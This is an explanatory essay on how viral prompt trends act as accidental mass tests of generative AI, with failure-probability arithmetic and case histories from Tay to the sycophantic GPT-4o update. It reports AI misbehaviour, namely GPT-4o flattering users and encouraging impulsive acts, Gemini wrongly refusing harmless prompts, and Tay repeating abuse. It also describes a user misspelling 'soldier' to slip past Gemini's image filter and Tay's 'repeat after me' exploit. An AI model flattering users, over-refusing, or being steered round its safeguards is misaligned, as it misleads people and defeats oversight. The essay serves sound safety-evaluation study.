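# Viral prompt trends as accidental mass tests of generative AI models

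## How one prompt run by millions of people tests a model

A prompt trend is a request to a generative AI model, or a template for one, that many people copy from each other and run within a short time. The model is a program that produces text or images, and the prompt is the user's input, which can be a sentence, a photograph, or often both. *How Nano Banana got its name*, Google's short history of the image model it released in August 2025, mentions two early examples, a figurine prompt that started in Thailand and a saree prompt that became popular in India.

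A viral prompt trend works as an unplanned test because thousands or millions of people give the same model nearly the same prompt within days, and some of them publish the results. If the model fails once in a hundred thousand tries, the developer's own testers will probably never see the failure, but the public probably will. How much anyone can learn from this depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

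### Why the same prompt can succeed and then fail

A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Image models start from random numbers. Two people who send the same prompt therefore get different outputs, and one of them may get a bad one. In language models, a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely fragments. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

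Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's refusals change when the same request is repeated. Larsen ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each (four temperatures, five random seeds) on four small open models. Another model, used as a grader, labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label. Requests for copyrighted text were the least consistent, with fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreeing for 89% of them. Some of this variation is noise in the grading, since two graders agreed on only 89% of the labels, and models this small are a poor guide to the percentages for today's commercial systems. But commercial systems also sample their outputs, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the next attempt will be refused.

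A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that running it once produces a given behaviour. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. They found that many prompts that seem to get only refusals have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, and that enough repetition produces the behaviour.

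A failure rate combines the elicitation probabilities of individual prompts across a prompt distribution, which is the mix of requests a model receives and the share each kind makes up. If request i has share w_i and elicitation probability p_i, the failure rate is the sum of w_i × p_i over all requests. Very different models can have the same failure rate. Suppose two models receive the same thousand prompts, all equally common. The first fails every time on one prompt and never on the rest, while the second fails once in a thousand runs on every prompt. Both have a failure rate of 0.1%. If one of these prompts, picked at random, goes viral, the second model will fail about once per thousand runs. The first will most likely not fail at all, but if the prompt it fails on is the one that spreads, every user will get the failure.

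What users see also depends on safeguards, which are filters and checks that block requests or outputs and are separate from the model's own training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied an image model in September 2026, describes several of these checks. A language model checks the request against policy before generation and can refuse it. A separate monitoring model then inspects the text and any uploaded images, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. If a model produced a bad image once in a thousand runs and the checks missed one bad image in a hundred, users would see one per 100,000 runs. This assumes that the misses are unrelated to the causes of the bad images, but they may well be related, because an odd request that makes the generator fail can make the monitor fail too.

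### The arithmetic of rare failures

Let p be the probability that one run fails and n the number of runs. A single run goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of failures is n × p. With p at 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of showing the failure at all. A million runs yield about ten failures, and the chance that a million people see none is roughly 1 in 22,000.

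The users in a trend do not send exactly the same prompt, so each run has its own probability of failure, p_i. Jones and colleagues give the probability of at least one failure as 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where the product is the chance that every run goes well. When all the p_i are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum. A million runs at 1 in 100,000 are about as likely to produce a failure as 999,000 runs that cannot fail plus 1,000 runs at 1 in 100, because the probabilities add up to 10 in both cases.

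Both formulas assume that the runs are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes the same assumption and warns that shared model state or temporary server faults can break it. The company may also change a filter halfway through the week of a trend. If runs were linked in these ways, the average would still be ten failures per million, but the counts would vary more, with none in one trend and a cluster in the next.

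Testers who have seen no failures in n runs want to know how large p, the probability of failure on each run, could still be. A common convention is to find the largest p at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 2.996/n, which people round to 3/n and call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave the rule as valid for n above 30 and recommended it to the authors' fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. The figures for a failure whose true probability is 1 in 100,000 are as follows.

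| Runs | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Expected failures | 95% upper limit if every run was clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

A model can complete 1,000 test runs without failing and still have a failure probability of 0.3%. At that rate, a million users each running the prompt once would produce about 3,000 failures, even if the testers did everything right.

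Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines the same limit by asking how far a test with no failures should move someone who is undecided between two failure rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set of harmful requests, such a result shifts the odds between 1% and 0.5% about fourteenfold towards the lower rate, which is good evidence. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, it shifts them by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run and finds that, for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test of that size with no failures cannot shift the odds by a factor of two. The failure in the table is slightly rarer than that. Kaur argues against dismissing such tests altogether, and the calculations support this for common harms. Rare failures have to be found by some other method,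 and prompt trends have been one, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

### Depth and breadth

A developer with a fixed number of test runs has to divide them between depth, which means running one prompt many times, and breadth, which means running many prompts once or a few times each. Standard safety benchmarks use breadth, which is the right choice if the aim is to measure an average.

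*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a 2025 paper, splits the uncertainty in a test score into prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers to one question, and data noise, the variation between questions. Call the data noise B and the prediction noise W. With N prompts and R runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is B/N + W/(N × R). If the total number of runs, N × R, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, but the first grows as more runs go to repeating prompts. R = 1 is therefore best as long as there are new prompts to draw. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a 2026 paper, measures the effect of repetition on a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, where differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance. Asking every question three times in the same words gave errors 1.6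 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the calls for new questions first and then for new wordings.

An average reveals little about any one prompt, however, and a trend concentrates on one prompt. Using a method borrowed from the stress testing of electronics, Broadwater ran about 90 safety prompts on several models, first in the usual shallow way (three runs each at temperature zero) and then many times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar shallow scores had substantially different failure rates when the prompts were repeated. Broadwater counted anything short of a safe, coherent reply as a failure, including gibberish, and part of the gap may come from the higher temperatures, but three runs per prompt were too few to reveal any difference between those models.

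A large company could run a single prompt 300,000 times, but nobody knows in advance which prompt will spread. Testing a thousand candidates to the same depth would take 300 million runs, each with an output that a person or program has to grade, and the next trend might not be among those candidates. Developers have looked for ways to avoid this work by extrapolating from small samples to rarer failures and by replaying real conversations through a model before its release.

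### What a trend adds to repetition

A viral prompt trend tests a model on many variations of one request. The copied text is usually a template, and each user adds their own photograph. Many people also translate the template, shorten it, or change a detail, and the model receives any earlier messages in the chat along with the request. If a million people pasted identical text and nothing else, the trend would only test one input many times, which a company could do with a short script.

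The best statistics on this come from Google. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used the Nano Banana models. Software grouped the conversations by topic under strict privacy protection, so that no researcher read a prompt or saw a picture. The researchers then picked out 375 groups that matched trends they knew from the press and social media, with titles such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". The selection was broad and included greeting cards and cat pictures. Nearly 80% of the conversations in these groups involved people. Users discarded the result and ran the same or nearly the same prompt again about twice as often as they asked for a small change, so a single user in a trend often tests the model more than once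 on nearly the same prompt.

Users' varied photos help expose rare failures, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a template works with almost every photo, but one photo in a thousand has some feature, such as two overlapping faces in poor light, that makes the model fail one time in ten. The average failure probability is 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs each of ten photos a hundred times has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, because probably none of the ten has the feature, and then repeating the runs would not help. Running a thousand different photos once each raises the chance to almost 10%. A million users, each running one photo once, would submit about a thousand photos with the feature and get about a hundred failures.

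People copy the versions of a prompt that gave somebody a striking picture, drop the dull ones, and then alter the survivors. This amounts to an unplanned search of the wordings close to the original, biased towards surprising results, some of which are failures. According to Kaur, a large test is informative about real use only if its inputs resemble what users will send and a pass holds beyond the exact wording tested. While a trend lasts, its inputs are by definition what users send, and the constant rewording tests whether a pass holds for other wordings.

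### The missing denominator

A viral prompt trend is a very good way to find a model's failures but a poor way to measure them, because people choose what to post.

If a prompt fails once in a thousand runs, a million runs will produce about 1,000 failures. Suppose people post half of those failures, because they are funny or alarming, and 1% of the normal pictures. That makes 500 posts of failures and 9,990 posts of normal results. Someone judging by these posts would put the failure rate near 5%, almost fifty times too high. The same 500 failure posts could also have come from a hundred million runs of a prompt that fails once in 100,000. The posts give only a partial count of failures and don't show how many times people ran the prompt.

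Retries further distort the public count of failures. Someone who runs a prompt twenty times has an 18% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, and may post only that result without mentioning the other nineteen. Followers also cannot see what came earlier in the chat or tell whether the image is fake. Failures can also be undercounted. A person whose family photo comes back with somebody undressed has good reason to tell no one, so the public count may miss the failures that hurt people most.

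The company that runs the model can count the runs, but to get a failure rate it also has to sample outputs and grade them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues counted what users asked for, but could not see what the model returned or whether anyone shared it. Before grading outputs, a company needs to know which failure to look for, and a viral post helps with that. One failure that others can reproduce shows that the model can produce that output. Kaur points out that, for a rare event, no number of clean runs could have settled that question.

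### Planned red-teaming, and the scale of use

Unlike a viral trend, red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, gives the testers a record of every prompt and reply. OpenAI reports one such test of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, using prompts its staff designed to produce forbidden images. On the model code-named Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image and the safeguards stopped 21.9%, leaving 1.09% where an unsafe image would have reached the user. That rate was 1.41% for the faster Flare model and 1.64% for the previous generation, though these differences are too small to rule out chance. OpenAI warns that the numbers do not represent production traffic, the real conversations users have with a released model, so the 1.09% rate can't be used to estimate how many unsafe images users receive.

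In such a test, finding no failures in a small category does not rule out a meaningful failure rate. For extremist content, both new models show 0.00% unsafe images. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in the category, but the percentages match what 39 prompts would produce (33 safe images and 6 blocked). If 39 is right, the true rate of unsafe images for prompts of that kind could still be almost 8%, by the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of prompts when none fail.

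Skilled testers can make up for running fewer tests. Kaur considers a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that would succeed nine times in ten against a flawed model and one time in ten against a sound one. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand runs, a single failed campaign of this sort provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark. A good red team can therefore be far more efficient than a crowd at testing for a failure it has thought to look for. But most people in a trend just want a nice picture of themselves, and they come across failures in requests that a red team had no reason to suspect.

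Users also generate far more images than any test does. Nano Banana had produced more than 200 million images within a week of its launch, according to Tucker-Ray and colleagues. The total was over 5 billion by early October 2025, according to *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images* (Marini, 2025) on Google's blog, and had passed 50 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published on September 8, reports that its own image models produce more than 3 billion images a week, or about 5,000 a second. That figure covers both ChatGPT and the interface other companies use to build on the models, so it includes some commercial work. OpenAI also used the announcement to help trends spread, introducing a button for sharing an image together with its prompt, so that others can run it on their own photos, and inviting readers to try an '80s portrait prompt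 that was "currently going viral".

At this volume, a trend can change the failure rate even though the model stays the same. For example, a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 that makes up one request in ten million would get 300 runs a week at 3 billion images a week. It would produce about one failure every three weeks, probably unnoticed. If a trend raised the prompt's share to one request in a hundred, it would get 30 million runs and produce 30,000 failures a week. Such a change in the mix of requests between testing and use is called distribution shift. Jones and colleagues note that a trial release to a small group does not protect against it, because the group's requests reflect what people were asking for at the time.

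## 2016 to April 2025: public failures and what companies concluded from them

Between 2016 and April 2025, users publicly exposed faults in five well-known AI products that the companies' own checks had missed or underrated. In four cases, one kind of input triggered the fault, and other people copied that input. In the fifth, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in ordinary conversations, so they could see the fault without a special prompt.

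### Tay, March 2016

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a flippant 19-year-old, on Twitter and other social platforms. Microsoft planned for Tay to learn and imitate the language patterns of the people it talked to, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that by the next day Tay had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets.

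Some of those tweets praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust or abused women. Many of the worst were copied from text that users had supplied. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) described how Tay would repeat whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". Anyone could use the phrase, and it apparently worked almost every time. A tester who thought of the phrase and of what people would add to it would have needed only one try to see the problem.

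Copying does not explain all of Tay's offensive replies, though. In an otherwise unremarkable exchange, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay mentioned Hitler in its answer. The writer for MIT Technology Review got an offensive reply about Taylor Swift after merely doubting that Tay could summarize an encyclopedia entry. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism.

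It is hard to tell whether these replies came from Tay's original training data or from what users had taught it that day. If Tay did learn from its conversations, each abusive message could have made a failure more likely for the next user. The conversations would then not be independent trials, and the number of bad tweets would be poor evidence about the model Microsoft had tested.

It is also unclear how much Microsoft had tested Tay. The company said on its website that Tay's training data had been cleaned and filtered, but The Verge could not establish how much it had prepared for abuse. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort by some users", which MIT Technology Review accepted as a partial explanation. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar argued that Microsoft should have included filters from the start, so that Tay would give a stock reply to words such as "genocide". Such filters would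 have worked even if the model itself had not learned to respond better.

Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch, deleted many of the tweets and announced "adjustments". On March 30 it accidentally put the bot back online during testing, and Tay failed again, this time without provocation from hostile users. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay got stuck in a loop and tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, until the tweets stopped and the account went private.

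### Twitter's photo cropping, September 2020

In 2018, Twitter (now X) began using a non-generative model to crop the photos people posted so that the previews fitted the screen. Twitter had trained the model on recordings of people's eye movements. The model divided each photo into a grid and predicted a saliency score for each point, an estimate of how strongly that point draws the human eye. The software then placed the crop around the highest-scoring point.

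Because the same photo always produced the same crop, users tested the system by varying the photos. On Friday, September 18, 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the previews favored Madland's face over a Black colleague's. By Monday, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), users were testing the cropping on people of different races, sexes and ages, mostly by putting two portraits in one picture. The most popular of these tweets got hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets.

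One user objected that a single example could not prove a systematic preference. Another ran 92 trials with portraits from a research collection, placing the faces on a plain white background. In that test the model favored Black faces, the opposite of what the viral posts suggested.

Twitter responded on October 1, 2020, with *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, disclosing that it had tested the model for bias before introducing it. Its staff had joined two faces in one picture, in random order, and recorded which face got the higher score. They repeated this 200 times for each pairing of groups (white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, male and female) and found no bias. The company apologized for not having shared the method and promised a more rigorous analysis.

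That analysis appeared in May 2021. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) used photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and drew 10,000 random pairs for each comparison, which gave a margin of error of about one percentage point. An unbiased model would pick each group half the time. The table shows the gaps Twitter reported in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), expressed as the share of pairs in which the first group got the crop. The last column shows how often, by calculation, a test with only 200 pairs would detect a gap of that size at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

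| Comparison | Crops on the first group | Chance that 200 pairs reveal the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% | about 60% |
| White and Black people | 54% | about 20% |
| White women and Black women | 57% | about 50% |
| White men and Black men | 52% | about 8% |

With 200 pairs, one group has to be favored about 57% of the time before chance is an unlikely explanation. The test before release would therefore have missed a racial gap of the size in the audit about four times in five. Around 1,200 pairs would have been enough to detect it four times in five. The earlier test used photos from a different collection, so the gap there may have been larger or smaller, but the test was too small to support much confidence in its result. Twitter could have found the problem without a viral trend by running its existing test on more pairs.

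The audit also shows that the viral posts were unreliable measurements. Users had complained that the model favoured white people over Black people and men over women, and that it cropped pictures of women to their chests or legs. The first complaint was right, though the gap was far smaller than the viral examples suggested. The second was wrong, because the model favoured women. For the third, Yee and colleagues examined 100 pictures of each sex and found at most three per group with the crop away from the head, usually on something like the number on a sports shirt. The audit is itself limited, because its margin of error covers the random pairing of photos but not the choice of people, and the smallest group contained only 213 people.

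The cause of the racial gap remained uncertain. When the researchers scored each photo separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, while the preference for women stayed. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, so lighter skin may have stood out more when two photos were combined in one image. This would also fit the user's opposite result on white backgrounds, but the researchers called the explanation speculative. They were more confident about why small differences in score matter. Faces in a group photo often get nearly equal scores, and the crop always goes to the highest one, so a trivial difference decides who is visible each time someone shares the photo.

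Twitter decided against trying to equalize the scores. It concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people", and by May 2021 its phone apps showed photos of standard proportions in full. The change had not yet reached the website in September.

From July 30 to August 6, 2021, the company also held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. Twitter (2021) published the model and its cropping code and invited anyone to look for further harms, for prizes of $500 to $3,500. About thirty entries arrived, most in the last few hours. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss technical university EPFL, found that the model favored young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other prizewinners found that it seldom picked out people in wheelchairs and preferred English text to Arabic script in memes. Entrants could run the model on as many pictures as they liked, whereas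 users in 2020 had mostly tested it by posting photos and looking at the previews.

The scoring rules gave extra points for harms that affect many people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this steered entrants away from problems affecting small groups such as transgender people, who may suffer the worst harm. An average over all users also obscures these problems. Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) concluded that the company could not solve such problems alone.

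### Gemini's images of historical people, February 2024

On February 21, 2024, almost three weeks after Google's chatbot Gemini became able to generate images of people, users started to point out that it depicted historical figures such as the American Founding Fathers as people of color (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Others got similar results for popes and for German soldiers of the Second World War.

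One widely shared prompt asked for a German soldier from 1943, with "soldier" misspelled. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024), the user misspelled it on purpose to get past a filter that blocked images of Nazis. The pictures appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniform. The prompt therefore exposed a weakness in the safeguards as well as the fault in the model, and a correctly spelled request might never have produced those images.

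Google acknowledged the inaccuracies the same day and promised to fix them immediately. A day later, it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people (Tom's Guide, *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar*, 2024).

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes on February 23 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world might ask for a picture of football players, for example, and would not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Raghavan did not explain how the model became more cautious.

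The first cause was a side effect of Google's training to correct a known fault in image generators. Testing only open requests, such as a person walking a dog, would have shown that the correction worked but missed the damage it did elsewhere. That damage appeared only in requests that already determined who should be in the picture, either explicitly ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or through the historical setting. Tests of such a correction need both kinds of prompt.

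Google published no failure rate, but users reproduced the fault with several historical subjects within a day or so, which suggests that the elicitation probability was high for this kind of prompt. If, say, half of all such images were wrong, a set of ten historical prompts would have missed the fault only about once in a thousand attempts. Including historical prompts in the test set therefore mattered much more than the total number of prompts. Even in public use, the fault did not become a scandal for three weeks, until a few people tried historical prompts and others copied them.

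Google's cofounder Sergey Brin said the company "definitely messed up", mostly because of "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that some responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. He warned that it would still make mistakes, and said Google would act whenever it identified one.

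### AI Overviews, May 2024

Three months later Google had a similar problem with its search engine, this time after much more testing. AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes above the search results, using pages the search engine has found. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the feature began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment. Google launched it for everyone in the United States in May 2024. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that it would reach hundreds of millions of people by the following week.

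Within days of the launch of Google's AI Overviews, users were sharing absurd answers. One overview answered "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question, and another recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. On May 30, Liz Reid, then head of Search, published a post titled *AI Overviews* that explained how Google had tested the feature, what caused the errors and how the company was fixing them.

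Before the launch, Google had red-teamed the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries and tried it on a proportion of live search traffic. In Google's own tests, the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older feature that quotes a web page at the top of the results. But Reid wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature" and entering many novel searches. Some of these searches were nonsense, apparently designed to produce errors.

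The question about rocks shows why a sample of typical queries was of little help. Hardly anyone had asked it before the screenshots spread, so a random sample of past searches would almost certainly not have included it. Serious pages on the subject were also scarce, which search engineers call a data void. One of the few pages that addressed the question was satire that a company selling geological software had republished on its website. The overview linked to that page and accurately repeated what it said. The suggestion to use glue came from a joke on a discussion forum.

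In these cases the language model had accurately summarized a bad source, so both answers would have passed a test that compared them with the pages behind them. To catch the errors, a tester would have had to ask whether each page was meant seriously.

Reid's defense was reasonable, since a bad answer to a question almost nobody asks affects almost nobody, and most of the people who later saw the answer had gone looking for it. But the exact question matters less than the class it belongs to. Satire and forum jokes were familiar parts of the web in 2024, and testers could have searched for topics on which they were the main source without guessing that anyone would ask about eating rocks. Google's own fixes addressed whole classes of queries. Its more than a dozen changes included better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and users' posts, and tighter limits on when an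 overview appears for health topics.

Google also reported a very large number of faked screenshots, including some that showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy, and depression, and said those overviews never appeared. It urged readers to run the searches themselves, which was sensible advice but a weak check, because Google was changing the system at the same time. Someone who failed to reproduce a screenshot in June could not tell whether it was fake or Google had already fixed the fault.

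To reassure the public, Google said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure is not a failure rate, because it covers only harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content, and many answers that were simply wrong would not count. It is also based on unique queries, so a question that a million people copied from a viral post counts once. A prompt trend could therefore give a bad answer to many more people without changing the figure.

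### The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The software developer Simon Willison found that account "relatively thin". On May 2 OpenAI published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) likened to a good engineering report on a service outage.

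According to OpenAI, when it trains an update, the model responds to prompts, several reward signals rate each response, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals are weighted and cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

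A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose a candid answer scores one point on the main signal and nothing on the others, and a flattering answer does the reverse. Candid answers win as long as the main signal carries more than half the total weight. If its weight starts at 65% and each of three changes lowers it by ten percentage points, any one change alone leaves it at 55%. The model stays candid, and the change would pass a separate test. All three together leave the weight at 35%, and training then favors flattery.

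The combined model then went through OpenAI's review and did well in the offline evaluations. These tests used fixed sets of prompts, without live users, and covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of the launch process.

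Staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. Some testers worried more about the change in tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare it with the old one. The results suggested that these users liked the new version. But the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained partly on their approval will score well in a test that also counts approval, and testing more users would not have corrected this bias.

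OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and the vague unease of a few experts. It launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

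The flattery differed from the earlier four faults because it affected replies to many kinds of ordinary request. Gemini's historical errors appeared only when someone asked for a historical picture, and the answer about rocks required a question that hardly anyone had asked. A modest sample would have revealed the increase in flattery to anyone who counted such replies. If an update raised the share of flattering replies from 5% to 15%, a comparison of about 140 replies from each version would detect the change four times in five. OpenAI published no such rates, but a fault that users notice across the product in two days cannot have been as rare as one reply in 100,000.

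OpenAI had not measured the right thing, and most of the changes it promised were meant to fix that. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and consider stopping a launch over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even if the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, since it had not announced this one in advance.

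OpenAI also said the fault mattered because people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. This change in use made the same flattery more dangerous. Public posts are a poor guide to this kind of harm, because a person who trusts a flattering answer has no reason to report it. In July 2025, a newspaper article described people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) followed, and set out to compare AI companies' statements on sycophancy with their actions.

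### The belief that release reveals what tests cannot

By the end of this period, many people believed that releasing a model reveals what tests cannot. The belief was already present in 2016, when MIT Technology Review called the Tay affair an excellent opportunity for Microsoft to learn. Reid expressed it for Google in the remark about millions of users. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations would not catch everything and that, for subtle matters such as tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems". The same belief supports the case for gradual release, in which a company offers a new model to a few users first.

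Public use brought all five faults to wide attention, but the evidence that no test could have found them is mixed. AI Overviews offer the strongest support, since Google had tested on real queries and the damaging ones were new. Even there, a search for satire and data voids might have found the problem. Twitter's test was too small, and Google's cofounder blamed the Gemini images on poor testing. At OpenAI, some testers had sensed that something was wrong before the launch, and the company overruled them.

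Real use can also mislead. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release to real users, and the company went ahead because those users liked the model. Public opinion turned against the flattering model only when enough people read its replies critically and objected, and by then it had reached ChatGPT's users at large.

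## 2024 to 2026: viral tests that anyone can repeat and check

Some viral prompts have an answer that anyone can check. A person with access to the model can run the prompt a hundred times, count the wrong answers and publish a failure rate that others can verify, rather than guess the rate from the results people choose to post. Four such trends spread between 2024 and early 2026. People asked models to count the letter r in "strawberry", copy a photo exactly, produce a seahorse emoji, and say whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The stakes were low, but the mistakes were easy to study, and researchers have now put the car-wash question and similar ones to models tens of thousands of times.

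### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) calls asking how many r's are in "strawberry" a "now-classic" way to trick a language model. Most models at the time answered two, but the correct answer is three.

The usual explanation is that software cuts the text into common fragments, called tokens, and passes the model a number for each one instead of the letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4's software splits the bare word "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Capitalizing the first letter, or putting a space or punctuation mark before the word, changes the split, and the variants they list use 22 different tokens. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the fragment has two r's, so the model has to learn that from its training text. According to *Counting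 Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024), a model that has not learned how many r's are in "str" will go wrong at the first token, however well it can add.

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) disputes this. It found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded that the main problem is counting and that tokens play no fundamental role. But a model that had not learned that "berry" contains a double r would produce the same pattern, and the paper lists this as a possible cause.

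Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of small models on identical data and gave one model in each pair extra information about how its tokens are spelled. In the largest pair, with about 0.9 billion parameters each, this raised accuracy on a letter-counting test from 12.6% to 27.4%. A lack of spelling information therefore causes some of the errors, but it can't be the only cause, at least in models this small, because the model with the extra information still got nearly three quarters of the answers wrong.

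Larger models could already get around the problem in 2024. According to the *Primer*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered correctly if the user first asked them to list the letters, which separates the letters before the model counts them. OpenAI's o1-preview, code-named "Strawberry", works through a problem before answering and got the original question right in about 22 seconds.

### Copying a photo 70 times

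A video posted in March 2025 shows what happened when a user gave ChatGPT a friend's picture and told it to "create the exact replica of this image, don't change a thing". The user fed each result back in with the same instruction, more than 70 times. The face changes a little with each copy, until a white woman has become a Black woman who looks nothing like her. A repost on April 28 got 9.1 million views, according to The Daily Dot's *People are feeding AI the same image 100 times*. Other users tried it with their own pictures, and some reported similar changes in race and weight.

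The explanation in the article comes from a Reddit user, not from a study. According to that user, the model generates a new picture that resembles the old one, with small biases, and the next copy starts from the altered picture. Other users blamed "model collapse", in which models get worse because developers train them on the output of earlier models. That is a different process, because nobody retrained the model between copies.

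If each copy is 1% darker than the one before, which nobody would notice, the brightness after 70 copies is 0.99^70, or about 49% of the original. If each copy is instead equally likely to be 1% darker or 1% brighter, most of the errors cancel, and the typical drift after 70 copies is about 1% times the square root of 70, or roughly 8%. A very large change therefore suggests a small error repeated in the same direction.

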